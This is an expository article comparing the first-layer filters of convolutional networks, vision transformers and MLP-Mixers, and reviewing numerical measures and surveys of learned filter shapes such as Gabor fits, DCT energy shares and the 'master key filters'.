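# First-layer filters of vision transformers and MLP-Mixers compared with convolutional kernels

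## The first layer in convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

An image-recognition network is a stack of layers, each of which uses trained weights to turn one array of numbers into another. The first layer works directly on pixels, so its weights line up with pixels and researchers can display them as small pictures. In convolutional neural networks, the standard architecture for computer vision from 2012 until about 2020, these pictures usually show striped edge detectors and blobs of colour once the network has trained on photographs.

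The vision transformer of 2020 and the MLP-Mixer of 2021 recognise images about as well as convolutional networks, given enough data, with fewer built-in assumptions about images. Their early weights therefore help show which features of a network come from the training photographs and which come from its architecture. The comparison needs some care, because weights in a Mixer layer and weights in a convolutional filter multiply different kinds of values.

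### Convolution and AlexNet's 96 filters

A filter, or kernel, is a set of weights that a layer multiplies with a patch of its input and sums to give one output number. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at regularly spaced positions across the image:

$$h_{i,j,d} = u_d + \sum_{a=0}^{k-1}\sum_{b=0}^{k-1}\sum_{c} V_{a,b,c,d}\; x_{si+a,\;sj+b,\;c}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ indexes its red, green and blue values, $d$ indexes the filters, $V$ contains their weights, $u_d$ is a constant, and $k$ is the width of a filter in pixels. The stride $s$ is the number of pixels the window moves between adjacent outputs. Each filter produces a grid of outputs, called a channel.

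The usual example is AlexNet, the eight-layer network of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 an ensemble of such networks cut the error rate in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, from 26.2% to 15.3%. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels and three colours, or 363 weights each, and a stride of 4. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the number of filter positions along each side of a 224-pixel image as $\lfloor(224-11)/4\rfloor+1=54$; with 227-pixel inputs it is 55. Because the stride is shorter than the filter, neighbouring windows share seven of their eleven columns, and a pixel away from the border contributes to between four and nine windows.

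*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier edition of the same textbook, derives convolution by starting with a fully connected layer, which builds in no assumptions, and adding two assumptions that reduce the number of weights. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input, so mapping a 1000×1000 image to an array of the same size takes $10^{12}$ weights. If shifting the image should only shift the output, every output must use the same weights, counted from its own position, which leaves about $4\cdot10^6$. If each output should also depend only on pixels within a distance $\Delta$, roughly $4\Delta^2$ weights remain, a few hundred in practice.

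Convolution assumes that nearby pixels are related and that the same filter is useful everywhere in an image. These assumptions are its inductive bias, meaning what an architecture assumes before it sees data. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can learn from fewer examples when its bias matches reality, but may fail to fit even its training data when it doesn't.

Neither assumption determines the pattern of weights inside the window. AlexNet's filters started as random numbers, and each filter's 363 weights could have taken any values, but training produced only a few kinds of pattern.

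### Stripes, blobs and opposite pairs

Many of AlexNet's filters are oriented stripes that fade out towards the edge of the window. The standard description of such a pattern is the Gabor filter, a sinusoidal wave under a Gaussian envelope:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

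- $\lambda$ is the wavelength, the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.
- $\theta$ is the direction across the stripes, so $\theta=0$ gives vertical ones.
- $\sigma$ sets how far the pattern reaches across the stripes before it fades. Relative to $\lambda$, it determines how many stripes are visible.
- $\gamma$ is the aspect ratio of the envelope. Along the stripes the pattern reaches $\sigma/\gamma$, so values below 1 give long, narrow filters.
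- $\psi$ is the phase. At 0 there is a bright bar in the middle with dark flanks. At a quarter turn, light meets dark at the centre, which makes the filter an edge detector. A half turn reverses every sign.

The Gabor function also fits the response profiles of simple cells in the cat's visual cortex. Researchers mostly label neural network filters "Gabor-like" by eye, though some have surveyed them numerically.

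The remaining familiar filter shape in AlexNet is the colour blob, a smooth spot with positive weights for one colour and negative weights for its opposite. It has no stripes and responds to broad differences in hue.

A less obvious regularity concerns phase. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, scaled each AlexNet filter $\phi_i$ to unit length and looked for its most nearly opposite partner in the same layer:

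$$\bar\phi_i=\arg\min_{\phi_j}\langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle,\qquad \mu_i=\langle\phi_i,\bar\phi_i\rangle$$

A value of $\mu_i=-1$ would mean that a filter's partner is its exact negative. Picking the minimum from a large set gives slightly negative values even for noise, so random Gaussian filters served as a baseline for the same search. AlexNet's first-layer values centred clearly below zero, while the random values centred very close to it. The partners in AlexNet's first layer look like photographic negatives of each other. The effect faded in deeper layers.

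Shang and colleagues attribute the pairs of opposite filters to the function that follows each filter. AlexNet passes every filter output through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,x)$, which sets negative values to zero. A filter that responds to a dark-to-light edge therefore outputs zero at a light-to-dark edge, and the network needs a second, reversed filter to register it. Shang and colleagues built an activation that outputs both $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, so that the second filter was unnecessary, and the pairs vanished. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with this activation and half as many filters had a test error of 8.37%, compared with 9.17% for the original. The pairs therefore depend on the rectifier, which is part of the architecture, and not only on the photographs.

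The training data also affect the first-layer filters. Dive into Deep Learning includes a small demonstration in which AlexNet trains on Fashion-MNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing enlarged from 28 to 224 pixels a side. Ten passes through the data moved the first-layer weights by only about 4% of their initial size, so the chapter displays the change in each filter instead of the filter itself. The changes are smooth brightness gradients and broad oriented bars, without the crisp edges that ImageNet produces. This fits the eightfold enlargement, which leaves no real detail finer than about eight pixels. The filters could not have shown colour blobs, because they have only one input channel. This is one short run on unusual images, but the shapes differed from those learned on ImageNet even though the architecture was nearly the same.

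### Patch embedding is also a convolution

The transformer is an architecture from language processing that works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image of $H\times W$ pixels and $C$ colour channels into $N=HW/P^2$ non-overlapping square patches, each $P$ pixels wide, and flattens each patch into a list of $P^2C$ numbers. A matrix $E$ of size $P^2C\times D$, shared by all patches, then maps each list to a token of $D$ numbers, a step called the patch embedding.

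In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the Base model size and 16 for the patch width. A 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 input numbers, which the Base model turns into 768 outputs, so the embedding matrix has 768×768 = 589,824 weights.

Written out for the patch in row $i$ and column $j$, output number $d$ is

$$\sum_{a=0}^{P-1}\sum_{b=0}^{P-1}\sum_{c} E_{(a,b,c),d}\;x_{Pi+a,\;Pj+b,\;c}$$

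This is the convolution formula with both the filter width and the stride equal to $P$. The formula for the number of positions gives the same number of patches per side, $(224-16)/16+1=14$. Each column of $E$, folded back into a 16×16 colour square, is a filter in the same sense as one of AlexNet's. The code published with *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence, computing the patch embedding with an ordinary convolutional layer whose kernel size and stride both equal the patch width.

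ViT-B/16 happens to have the same number of inputs and outputs per patch, 768, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the Base width from the language model BERT. This makes its embedding complete, meaning it has enough outputs to copy every colour value of every pixel, so the filters do not have to summarise the patch. ViT-L/32 maps 3,072 inputs to 1,024 outputs and has to discard some information, so its embedding is compressing. ViT-L/16 maps 768 inputs to 1,024 outputs, so its embedding is overcomplete. AlexNet's first layer is strongly compressing within each window, with 363 inputs and 96 outputs, but because its windows overlap, it turns the 150,528 numbers in a whole image into 279,936, while ViT-B/16 keeps the total at 150,528.

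ViT also differs from AlexNet in having no rectifier right after the filters. It adds a learned vector for each patch's position and passes the result on, so negative outputs are not set to zero. The argument about opposite pairs therefore gives no reason to expect them among patch-embedding filters.

The patches then exchange information through self-attention. For each image, the network derives vectors from the tokens, uses the similarity between them to compute how much each patch should draw on every other, and takes a weighted sum. Because these weights change with the image, ViT, unlike the MLP-Mixer, has no fixed set of weights between patches to plot beside a convolutional kernel.

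### The Mixer layer

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plainest kind of neural network, here two fully connected layers with a nonlinear function between them. Tolstikhin and colleagues built a whole vision network from MLPs, without self-attention and without any convolution after the patch embedding. The embedded image is a table $X$ with $S$ rows, one per patch, and $C$ columns, one per channel ($C$ now counts the outputs of the embedding and no longer the colours). Each Mixer layer changes the table in two steps:

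$$U_{*,i}=X_{*,i}+W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}\big),\qquad i=1\dots C$$

$$Y_{j,*}=U_{j,*}+W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(U)_{j,*}\big),\qquad j=1\dots S$$

LayerNorm rescales each patch's vector to a standard mean and spread, and $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The upper line is token mixing, which combines the values in one column, that is, the values of a single channel at all patches. It uses the same $W_1$ and $W_2$ for every channel. The lower line is channel mixing, which combines the channels of a single patch, using the same $W_3$ and $W_4$ for every patch. Each step adds its result to its input.

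Mixer-B/16 has 12 such layers, with 196 patches and 768 channels. In each layer, the token-mixing MLP has 384 hidden units, so $W_1$ is a 384×196 matrix. Each row has one weight per patch and can be displayed as a 14×14 image. The channel-mixing MLP has 3,072 hidden units. Token mixing therefore accounts for only about 3% of a layer's weights, although it is the only place where patches interact.

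Using one token-mixing MLP for all channels is unusual, since convolutional networks that filter each channel separately give each one its own kernel. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried a separate MLP for every channel, which multiplies the number of token-mixing weights by 768, and saw no noticeable improvement.

"MLP-Mixer: An all-MLP Architecture for Vision" describes the Mixer as "a very special CNN". Channel mixing is a convolution with a 1×1 filter, and token mixing is a convolution whose filter covers the entire image and is the same for all channels. The description is correct, but a filter as large as the image cannot slide across it. Each hidden unit in token mixing has its own free weight for each patch, so the units need not be shifted copies of one another. A convolutional layer has this shift structure by construction, while a Mixer can only learn it from data.

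### Which assumptions remain

| | Convolutional network | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first-layer filters at every position | yes | yes | yes |
| First-layer windows | overlapping (in AlexNet, 11 pixels wide at stride 4) | separate 16×16 patches | separate 16×16 patches |
| Neighbouring pixels inside a window | tied to the pixel grid by the overlap | no special relation | no special relation |
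| Reach of the next spatial step | a small neighbourhood | all patches | all patches |
| Weights between positions | fixed, same pattern everywhere | computed for each image | fixed, free for each patch |

ViT and the Mixer both still divide the image into a grid of patches, which puts 256 neighbouring pixels into each token, and apply the same map to every patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues name only one other place where they build two-dimensional structure into ViT by hand, which is when they interpolate the position vectors to use the model on larger images. ViT has to learn everything else about how the patches are arranged relative to one another.

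AlexNet's weights are also free inside their window, but the row about neighbouring pixels differs because AlexNet's windows overlap. A pixel can sit near the right edge of one window and in the middle of the next, so if the pixels were scrambled, no rearrangement of the weights could compensate everywhere. In a patch embedding, each pixel has one place in one patch. Scrambling the pixels within every patch in the same way and reordering the rows of $E$ to match leaves the output unchanged.

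Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. In one version, they shuffled the order of the patches and the pixels inside each patch, using the same permutations for all images. The Mixer's accuracy curve matched its curve for normal images, while the ResNet's accuracy dropped significantly. In another version, they used a fixed permutation to scatter the pixels over the entire image. The ResNet's accuracy fell by about 75% and the Mixer's by about 45%, which shows how much the Mixer relies on the patch grid.

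A patch embedding does not inherently favour a smooth stripe over the same weights in scrambled order, and token mixing does not inherently favour smooth patterns across the patches. If smooth patterns appear after training from random weights, they must therefore come from the images, including any crops and distortions applied during training. This conclusion is weaker for a convolutional filter, because the overlap between neighbouring windows already brings in the geometry of the pixel grid.

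Architectures that make fewer assumptions about images need more training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 and a ResNet-50 that requires similar compute on subsets of JFT-300M. The transformer performed much worse than the ResNet with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. Weights learned from too little data may differ from those the same architecture would learn with more.

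### Two ways to compare

Patch-embedding filters can be compared with convolutional kernels pixel by pixel. In both ViT-B/16 and AlexNet, each first-layer filter weight multiplies one colour value of one pixel, so a stripe four pixels wide means the same in both. But the patch embedding is itself a convolution, so the comparison shows only the combined effect of removing overlap, enlarging the window and changing the later layers. It cannot show what happens when the filter is not shared across positions.

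Published comparisons have not always used equivalent filters. Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, showed AlexNet's 96 kernels next to 28 patterns from a ViT embedding. They reported oriented structure in both and a wider spread in the transformer, which they considered consistent with its ability to relate distant parts of an image. But an embedding filter covers only one patch, so it cannot itself relate distant parts. The 28 patterns were also principal components, the orthogonal patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of filters, and these need not look like any single filter. The transformer's patches were 32 pixels wide, while AlexNet's kernels were 11 pixels wide. Either of these differences could explain the wider spread.

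Token-mixing weights have to be compared with convolutional kernels differently. A row of $W_1$ drawn on its 14×14 grid looks about as large as an 11×11 kernel, but as Tolstikhin and colleagues note, each of its weights corresponds to a whole 16×16 patch. Stripes that repeat every four weights therefore repeat every 64 pixels in the image. The picture also cannot contain a colour blob, because the unit processes one channel at a time.

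The first token-mixing layer's effect on pixels also depends on the embedding. Ignoring normalisation, a hidden unit with patch weights $w_1,\dots,w_{196}$, applied to channel $c$, acts as a single filter spanning the whole image. This filter consists of 196 copies of embedding filter $c$, one in each patch, with copy $p$ multiplied by $w_p$. The same unit does this with all 768 embedding filters. A light-to-dark boundary in a picture of the unit's weights therefore shows that it contrasts an embedding filter's responses on one side of the image with those on the other. That filter may be a stripe, a blob or something with no obvious form, so the unit does not necessarily detect an edge in brightness. Some of these units resemble convolutional filters, even forming pairs of opposite phase, but the resemblance is in how their weights are arranged across patches, at sixteen times the scale.

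## Measuring filter shapes, with convolutional networks as the baseline

Numerical measures let researchers compare thousands of filters from different networks without judging each one by eye, but every measure also gives good scores to some patterns that are clearly not edge detectors. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of filters from convolutional networks and of untrained filters.

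In the formulas, $w_{x,y}$ is the weight in column $x$ and row $y$ of a filter $k$ pixels wide, for a single colour or channel. The energy of a filter is the sum of its squared weights.

### Five measures of shape

The residual of a Gabor fit measures how far a filter departs from the Gabor formula. A fitting program adjusts the position, orientation, wavelength, width, aspect ratio, phase and amplitude $A$ of a Gabor filter $g$ until the match is as close as possible. The residual is the share of energy that the best match leaves unexplained:

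$$R=\min_{A,x_0,y_0,\theta,\lambda,\sigma,\gamma,\psi}\frac{\sum_{x,y}\big(w_{x,y}-A\,g(x-x_0,\,y-y_0)\big)^2}{\sum_{x,y}w_{x,y}^2}$$

A residual of 0 is a perfect fit. The program adjusts eight numbers, which is few compared with the 121 weights per colour of an AlexNet filter, but a 3×3 filter has only nine weights, so a Gabor function can come close to almost any 3×3 pattern. Blobs can have a low residual as well as stripes, because a Gabor function becomes a plain Gaussian spot when its wavelength is much longer than its envelope. The fitted wavelength therefore has to be read along with the residual. The search can also stop at a poor match, which makes the residual too high, so it's worth running it from several starting points.

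The spectral peak-to-mean ratio is quicker to compute. A two-dimensional Fourier transform writes the filter as a sum of waves, and $|F_{u,v}|$ is the strength of the wave with $u$ cycles across the window and $v$ cycles down it. Regular stripes put most of their strength into a few waves, so the strongest wave stands out from the average:

$$P=\frac{\max_{u,v}|F_{u,v}|}{\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{u,v}|F_{u,v}|}$$

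A filter with a single non-zero weight contains all waves equally and scores 1. Unless the calculation leaves out the constant wave, a completely flat filter scores $k^2$, the maximum, although it has no stripes. The Gaussian envelope of a Gabor filter spreads its strength over neighbouring waves, so the filter scores lower than the same stripes would without fading. Scores from different filter sizes are not comparable, because a larger window contains more waves and the largest of many random values tends to be higher than the largest of a few. Gaussian noise scores about 1.7 on average in a 3×3 window and about 2.6 in a 16×16 window.

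The discrete cosine transform (DCT), known from JPEG compression, splits a filter into $k^2$ fixed patterns. For a 3×3 filter these come from three one-dimensional patterns:

$$b_0=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,1,1),\qquad b_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,0,1),\qquad b_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(1,-2,1)$$

Using $b_u$ across the filter and $b_v$ down it gives nine patterns, and the share of the filter's energy in each is

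$$e_{u,v}=\frac{\big(\sum_{x,y}w_{x,y}\,b_u(x)\,b_v(y)\big)^2}{\sum_{x,y}w_{x,y}^2}$$

The shares add up to 1. The pattern with $u=v=0$ is constant, $e_{1,0}$ is the share of the horizontal gradient, and $e_{0,1}$ is the share of the vertical gradient. The Sobel kernel, a classic hand-made edge detector, serves as an example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The kernel's energy is $1+1+4+4+1+1=12$. The horizontal gradient pattern has $-1/\sqrt6$ throughout the left column, zeros in the middle and $1/\sqrt6$ throughout the right. Multiplying it by the kernel element by element and summing gives $8/\sqrt6$, whose square is 10.67, or 88.9% of 12. The other 11.1% comes from the pattern with $b_1$ across and $b_2$ down, because the kernel's middle row has twice the weight of the other rows. The constant pattern contributes nothing because the kernel's weights sum to zero.

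The individual shares depend on the filter's orientation. The diagonal version of the kernel, with rows (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, −1, 0), puts exactly half of its energy into each gradient. Adding the two gradient shares mostly removes this dependence. The low-order patterns still describe only slow changes across the window, so a filter with fine, regular stripes has little energy in them.

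Spatial autocorrelation measures smoothness, that is, whether adjacent weights tend to be similar. With $\mathcal N$ as the set of horizontally or vertically adjacent pairs and $\bar w$ as the filter's mean weight, a common form is

$$\rho=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{(p,q)\in\mathcal N}(w_p-\bar w)(w_q-\bar w)}{\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_p (w_p-\bar w)^2}$$

Blobs and broad stripes score high. Across stripes of wavelength $\lambda$, however, the correlation between neighbouring pixels is roughly $\cos(2\pi/\lambda)$. This is zero when the wavelength is four pixels and negative when it is shorter, so a sharp edge detector can score lower than a smudge.

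The correlation between a filter's colour channels is usually summarised as the average of the correlations between its red and green, red and blue, and green and blue weights. A grey filter scores 1, and a filter whose red weights are the exact opposite of its green and blue weights scores $(-1-1+1)/3=-0.33$. The score doesn't reflect shape, and averaging it over a layer hides differences between filters. A layer that is half grey filters and half such red-versus-cyan filters averages 0.33, as does a layer in which the colours of every filter are only weakly correlated.

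The formulas give these values for some simple 3×3 patterns:

| Pattern | Peak-to-mean ratio | Energy in constant and two gradients | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9 | 100% | undefined |
| One weight in the centre | 1 | 11% | −0.25 |
| Sobel kernel | 3 | 89% | 0.5 |
| Columns 1, −1, 1 | 3.6 | 11% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, on average | about 1.7 | 33% | −0.125 |

The alternating columns have the clearest stripes in the table, but they score near or below noise on two of the three measures. All five measures also give a filter and its negative the same score, so finding pairs of opposite phase requires a separate search, such as the one Shang and colleagues ran on AlexNet.

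### Untrained filters as a control

Noise does not score zero on most of these measures, so a study has to measure untrained filters too. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) does this for the first layer of a small network with three convolutional layers. After 40 passes through 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 75% accuracy on test images, and its first-layer filters had a peak-to-mean ratio of 1.99±0.52. Before training, when the network classified at the chance level of 10%, the ratio was 1.73±0.45.

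The gap is about half a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen trained filter scores better than a randomly chosen untrained one only about 65% of the time. Leutenegger concludes that training did not produce markedly more Gabor-like filters at this scale, and describes the filters as patches of opposing colours without clear orientation. Without the control, a reader might have taken 1.99 as a sign of Gabor-like structure.

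Leutenegger also trained the network with three other learning rules, meant to be more biologically plausible than standard backpropagation. They scored 1.82, 1.79 and 1.73, so one of them scored the same as the random weights. The paper is mainly a comparison with human brain scans, and according to a revision note, the headline result of that comparison depends on how one analyses the data. The note contains no criticism of the filter scores, but nobody re-tested them.

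This is a weak baseline for photographs in general, because the images are only 32 pixels wide and the network was trained on few of them. Training on ImageNet can produce much clearer stripes, as AlexNet's filters show. Low scores on a small dataset are therefore little evidence of what an architecture can learn.

### The convolutional baseline moves with training

First-layer scores depend on how the network is trained, even for one convolutional architecture and one set of photographs. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, compared three copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network with 64 filters in its first layer. All three were trained on ordinary colour photographs from ImageNet, but with different training targets.

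The baseline network learned from hard labels, which name one correct class per image. Another network learned only from soft labels, the probabilities that a separate teacher network assigns to all 1,000 classes. The teacher had never seen colour photographs. It had learned from recordings by an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness, pointed at ImageNet pictures on a monitor. The remaining network learned from a mixture of both. The training loss was

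$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{hard}}+\alpha T^2\,\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}$$

with $\alpha=0$ for the baseline, $\alpha=1$ for soft labels only and $\alpha=0.2$ for the mixture. $T=3$ is a temperature that flattens the probabilities before the network compares its own with the teacher's.

| Training target | Colour-channel correlation | Spatial autocorrelation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
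| Hard labels | 0.549 | 0.391 | 73.9% |
| Mixture | 0.544 | 0.398 | 69.7% |
| Soft labels only | 0.747 | 0.575 | 53.5% |

The soft-labels-only network has smoother filters than the baseline, and its three colour channels are more correlated. A vision transformer embedding with a colour-channel correlation of 0.65 would look greyer than the baseline but more colourful than the soft-labels-only network, although both of these networks are ResNet-34s trained on the same photographs.

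The experiment doesn't isolate soft labels as the cause. The teacher had no information about colour, and an ordinary teacher might have had a different effect. The soft-label part of the training also used lighter augmentation, without two of the strong random distortions used in the hard-label part. Kihara and colleagues argue that lighter augmentation cannot by itself create smooth, oriented filters, since it only leaves out disturbances. That is plausible, but they report first-layer correlations for just these three networks, none of which combines hard labels with light augmentation.

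Their results depend heavily on the choice of measure. In another measurement, they matched each first-layer filter in one network with its most similar filter in another and averaged the similarities. The average was between 0.53 and 0.58 for every pair of networks, so by this measure the soft-label network did not stand out in the first layer.

### CNN Filter DB

Larger surveys cover many networks, but most of their filters come from deeper layers. The largest, *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), collected 1,464,797,156 3×3 filters from 21,436 layers in 647 publicly available models. These covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets, though 355 of the models were ImageNet classifiers. The survey counts each pair of input and output channels as one filter, so a first-layer filter for colour images is stored as three separate 3×3 patterns and its colour structure is lost.

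To compare two groups of models, Gavrikov and Keuper first divide each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only the shape matters. They write the nine weights as a row, stack the rows into a table and compute the principal components. Every filter then becomes a set of nine coefficients, one per component. For each component $i$, they draw a histogram of the coefficients with 70 bins in both groups, called $P_i$ and $Q_i$, and add up the differences:

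$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i \hat a_i\sum_{b}\big(P_i(b)-Q_i(b)\big)\log\frac{P_i(b)}{Q_i(b)}$$

Here $b$ runs over the bins and $\hat a_i$ is the share of variance that component $i$ explains. The inner sum is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. $D$ is zero when all the histograms match and has no upper limit. For scale, when networks were retrained from new random starting weights, $D$ stayed below 0.00053 for ResNet-9 and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2. Because $D$ treats each component separately, it would not reflect a change in how the components combine within a filter.

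Gavrikov and Keuper also measure how varied the filters in a layer are, using the entropy of the variance shares:

$$H=-\sum_i\hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i$$

$H$ is 0 if all filters in a layer are scaled copies of one pattern, and $\log_{10}9\approx0.95$ if all nine components are equally important, as in noise. To find out when a layer is indistinguishable from noise, they generated 1,000 sets of random filters at each set size, from two to about two million filters, and fitted a curve to the lowest entropies. The curve serves as another untrained control, adjusted for the number of filters. $H$ averaged 0.69 across trained layers, falling from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

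Filters from models trained for classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation were similar, partly because many of the non-classification models contain a classification network. The clear exception was the discriminator in generative adversarial networks, the part that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Its filters looked almost random. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the discriminator can no longer tell the images apart once the generator becomes good, but they didn't test this.

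The distribution of filter shapes was similar across most categories of training images. Medical scans were an exception, which Gavrikov and Keuper attributed to layers full of near-zero or redundant filters. Fractal images also differed somewhat. Some categories contained too few models to judge. The texture category, for example, had only one model, a discriminator.

**Architecture.** Gavrikov and Keuper surveyed 391 models in an earlier paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), and found the largest shifts in filter distributions between individual architectures. Within a family such as the ResNets, shifts were negligible and mostly independent of the training data. The larger survey confirmed the similarity within families.

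Filter shapes differed more between layers that were further apart, and the last tenth of a network was the most distinctive. Classifiers differed from one another most in their first and last layers. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that this contradicts the common advice to keep early layers fixed when adapting a classifier to new images.

The finding about early layers is relevant to transformers, but it leaves out the first layers of AlexNet and the standard ResNets. Their filters are 11×11 and 7×7 respectively, sizes the database does not include. For these networks, the "first tenth" starts after the layer that takes pixels as input.

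### Shared eigenvectors and cosine energy

Is there a common set of shapes behind these similar distributions? Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for one in VGG-11, a plain network with eight convolutional layers. They enlarged its filters to 7×7 to make the shapes easier to see. For each layer, they flattened the filters into lists $w^{(o,i)}$ of $k^2$ weights, one for each output channel $o$ and input channel $i$, and computed how the weights at different positions vary together:

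$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}C_{\text{in}}}\sum_{o,i}w^{(o,i)}\,w^{(o,i)\top}$$

The eigenvectors of this $k^2\times k^2$ matrix are, apart from centring, the principal components of the layer's filters.

From the second layer onwards, all layers had nearly the same leading eigenvectors, which widened only slightly with depth. The same set appeared with 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and downsized ImageNet images. It even appeared, slightly distorted, in a network that had learned random labels for ImageNet images. The first layer had a different set, so the "universal" eigenvectors do not apply to the layer that corresponds to a patch embedding.

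Guth and Ménard then built networks around this set. They replaced each ordinary convolution with ten frozen filters, the first five eigenvectors and their negatives, which they applied to every channel separately. A rectifier followed, then a trainable layer that only mixes channels. Pairing each filter with its negative preserves the full response despite the rectifier, as in the two-sided activation of Shang and colleagues. Guth and Ménard report that these networks recover most of the original performance, but they don't give a figure.

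Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, applied the cosine transform to two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Averaged over the 3×3 filters in all layers, the constant pattern and the two gradients held 79% of the energy in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet-50. Random starting weights spread their energy evenly over all nine patterns, so these three hold 33%. They then deleted the other six patterns from every filter and retrained the rest for eight passes, after which VGG16 kept 92% of its original accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 94%.

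ResNet-50 lost 38% of its energy but only 6% of its accuracy after retraining, so energy is a poor guide to importance. Without retraining, the accuracy loss was much larger. In networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the three patterns again gave 91% to 92% of normal accuracy. VGG16 dropped to 44% with the constant pattern alone, so the network relies mostly on the gradients to detect changes across the image.

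Smoothness alone could explain much of this concentration. Consider a model of random 3×3 filters in which horizontally or vertically adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. On average, the constant pattern holds 37% of the energy in these filters and the two gradients together hold 31%. The total of 68% lies between the values for ResNet-50 and VGG16, which neighbour correlations of about 0.42 and 0.65, respectively, would reproduce. Smooth random filters of any size also have leading eigenvectors that resemble cosine patterns. Therefore, neither the energy shares nor the shared eigenvectors prove that individual filters have the same shapes. To show that, a study would have to rule out smooth random filters, as well as plain noise, as an explanation.

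### The master key filters

Individual filters recur in networks with depthwise convolutions. A depthwise layer gives each channel its own $k\times k$ filter, and a separate step mixes the channels. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) gathered more than a million 5×5 filters and more than a million 7×7 filters from such layers. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to describe each filter with a single number between 0 and 1.

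Varying that number produced a continuous series of patterns, which Babaiee and colleagues divided by eye into about ten types. The most common were bright centres with dark surrounds and the reverse, which resemble a difference of Gaussians (a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one). Others resembled the first and second derivatives of that difference, or small crosses. A 7×7 filter counted as classified if its cosine dissimilarity to the nearest pattern was below 0.3.

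By this standard, 97% of the filters in the small version of ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, had one of the shapes. The share was 81% in HorNet, 79% in MogaNet and 57% in ConvMixer. Random noise would almost never meet the standard, because the cosine similarity between random 7×7 patterns scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The threshold is still loose, because a similarity of 0.7 means the pattern accounts for only about half of the filter's energy.

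The share also depends on the starting weights. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvMixer for 50 epochs from random weights and again from filters that already had these shapes. Starting from the shaped filters raised the classified share from 57% to 96% and accuracy from 66.4% to 69.0%. They ran this comparison only once, but it suggests that training tends to leave such shapes in place and that a low share can reflect noise left over from the random starting weights.

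Later work by the same group reduced the patterns to eight "master key filters" of 7×7 weights, through a step-by-step search on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. The master key hypothesis is that depthwise filters tend towards one general set, regardless of dataset, architecture and depth. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, compared the eight with scale-space theory, which derives from symmetry assumptions that a vision system should use Gaussian filters and their derivatives. They describe the filters as follows:

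- Four are very fine first derivatives that sit about half a pixel off centre.
- Two are centred first derivatives, one for each direction, at a somewhat coarser scale.
- One is a Gaussian blob.
- One sharpens the image by subtracting a smoothed second derivative.

None of the eight has several parallel stripes like a typical Gabor filter. But a Gaussian derivative looks much like a Gabor filter with barely one cycle under its envelope, so in a 7×7 window the choice of name is partly convention.

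Lindeberg and colleagues fitted their formulas in several ways, including minimising the difference from the learned weights, as a Gabor fit does, and matching their spatial spread, measured as the variance of the absolute weights around their centre. They then replaced the learned filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the fitted ones. Matching the spread gave clearly better accuracy than minimising the difference, and came close to the accuracy of the learned filters. The formula closest to the learned weights is therefore not necessarily the best substitute for them.

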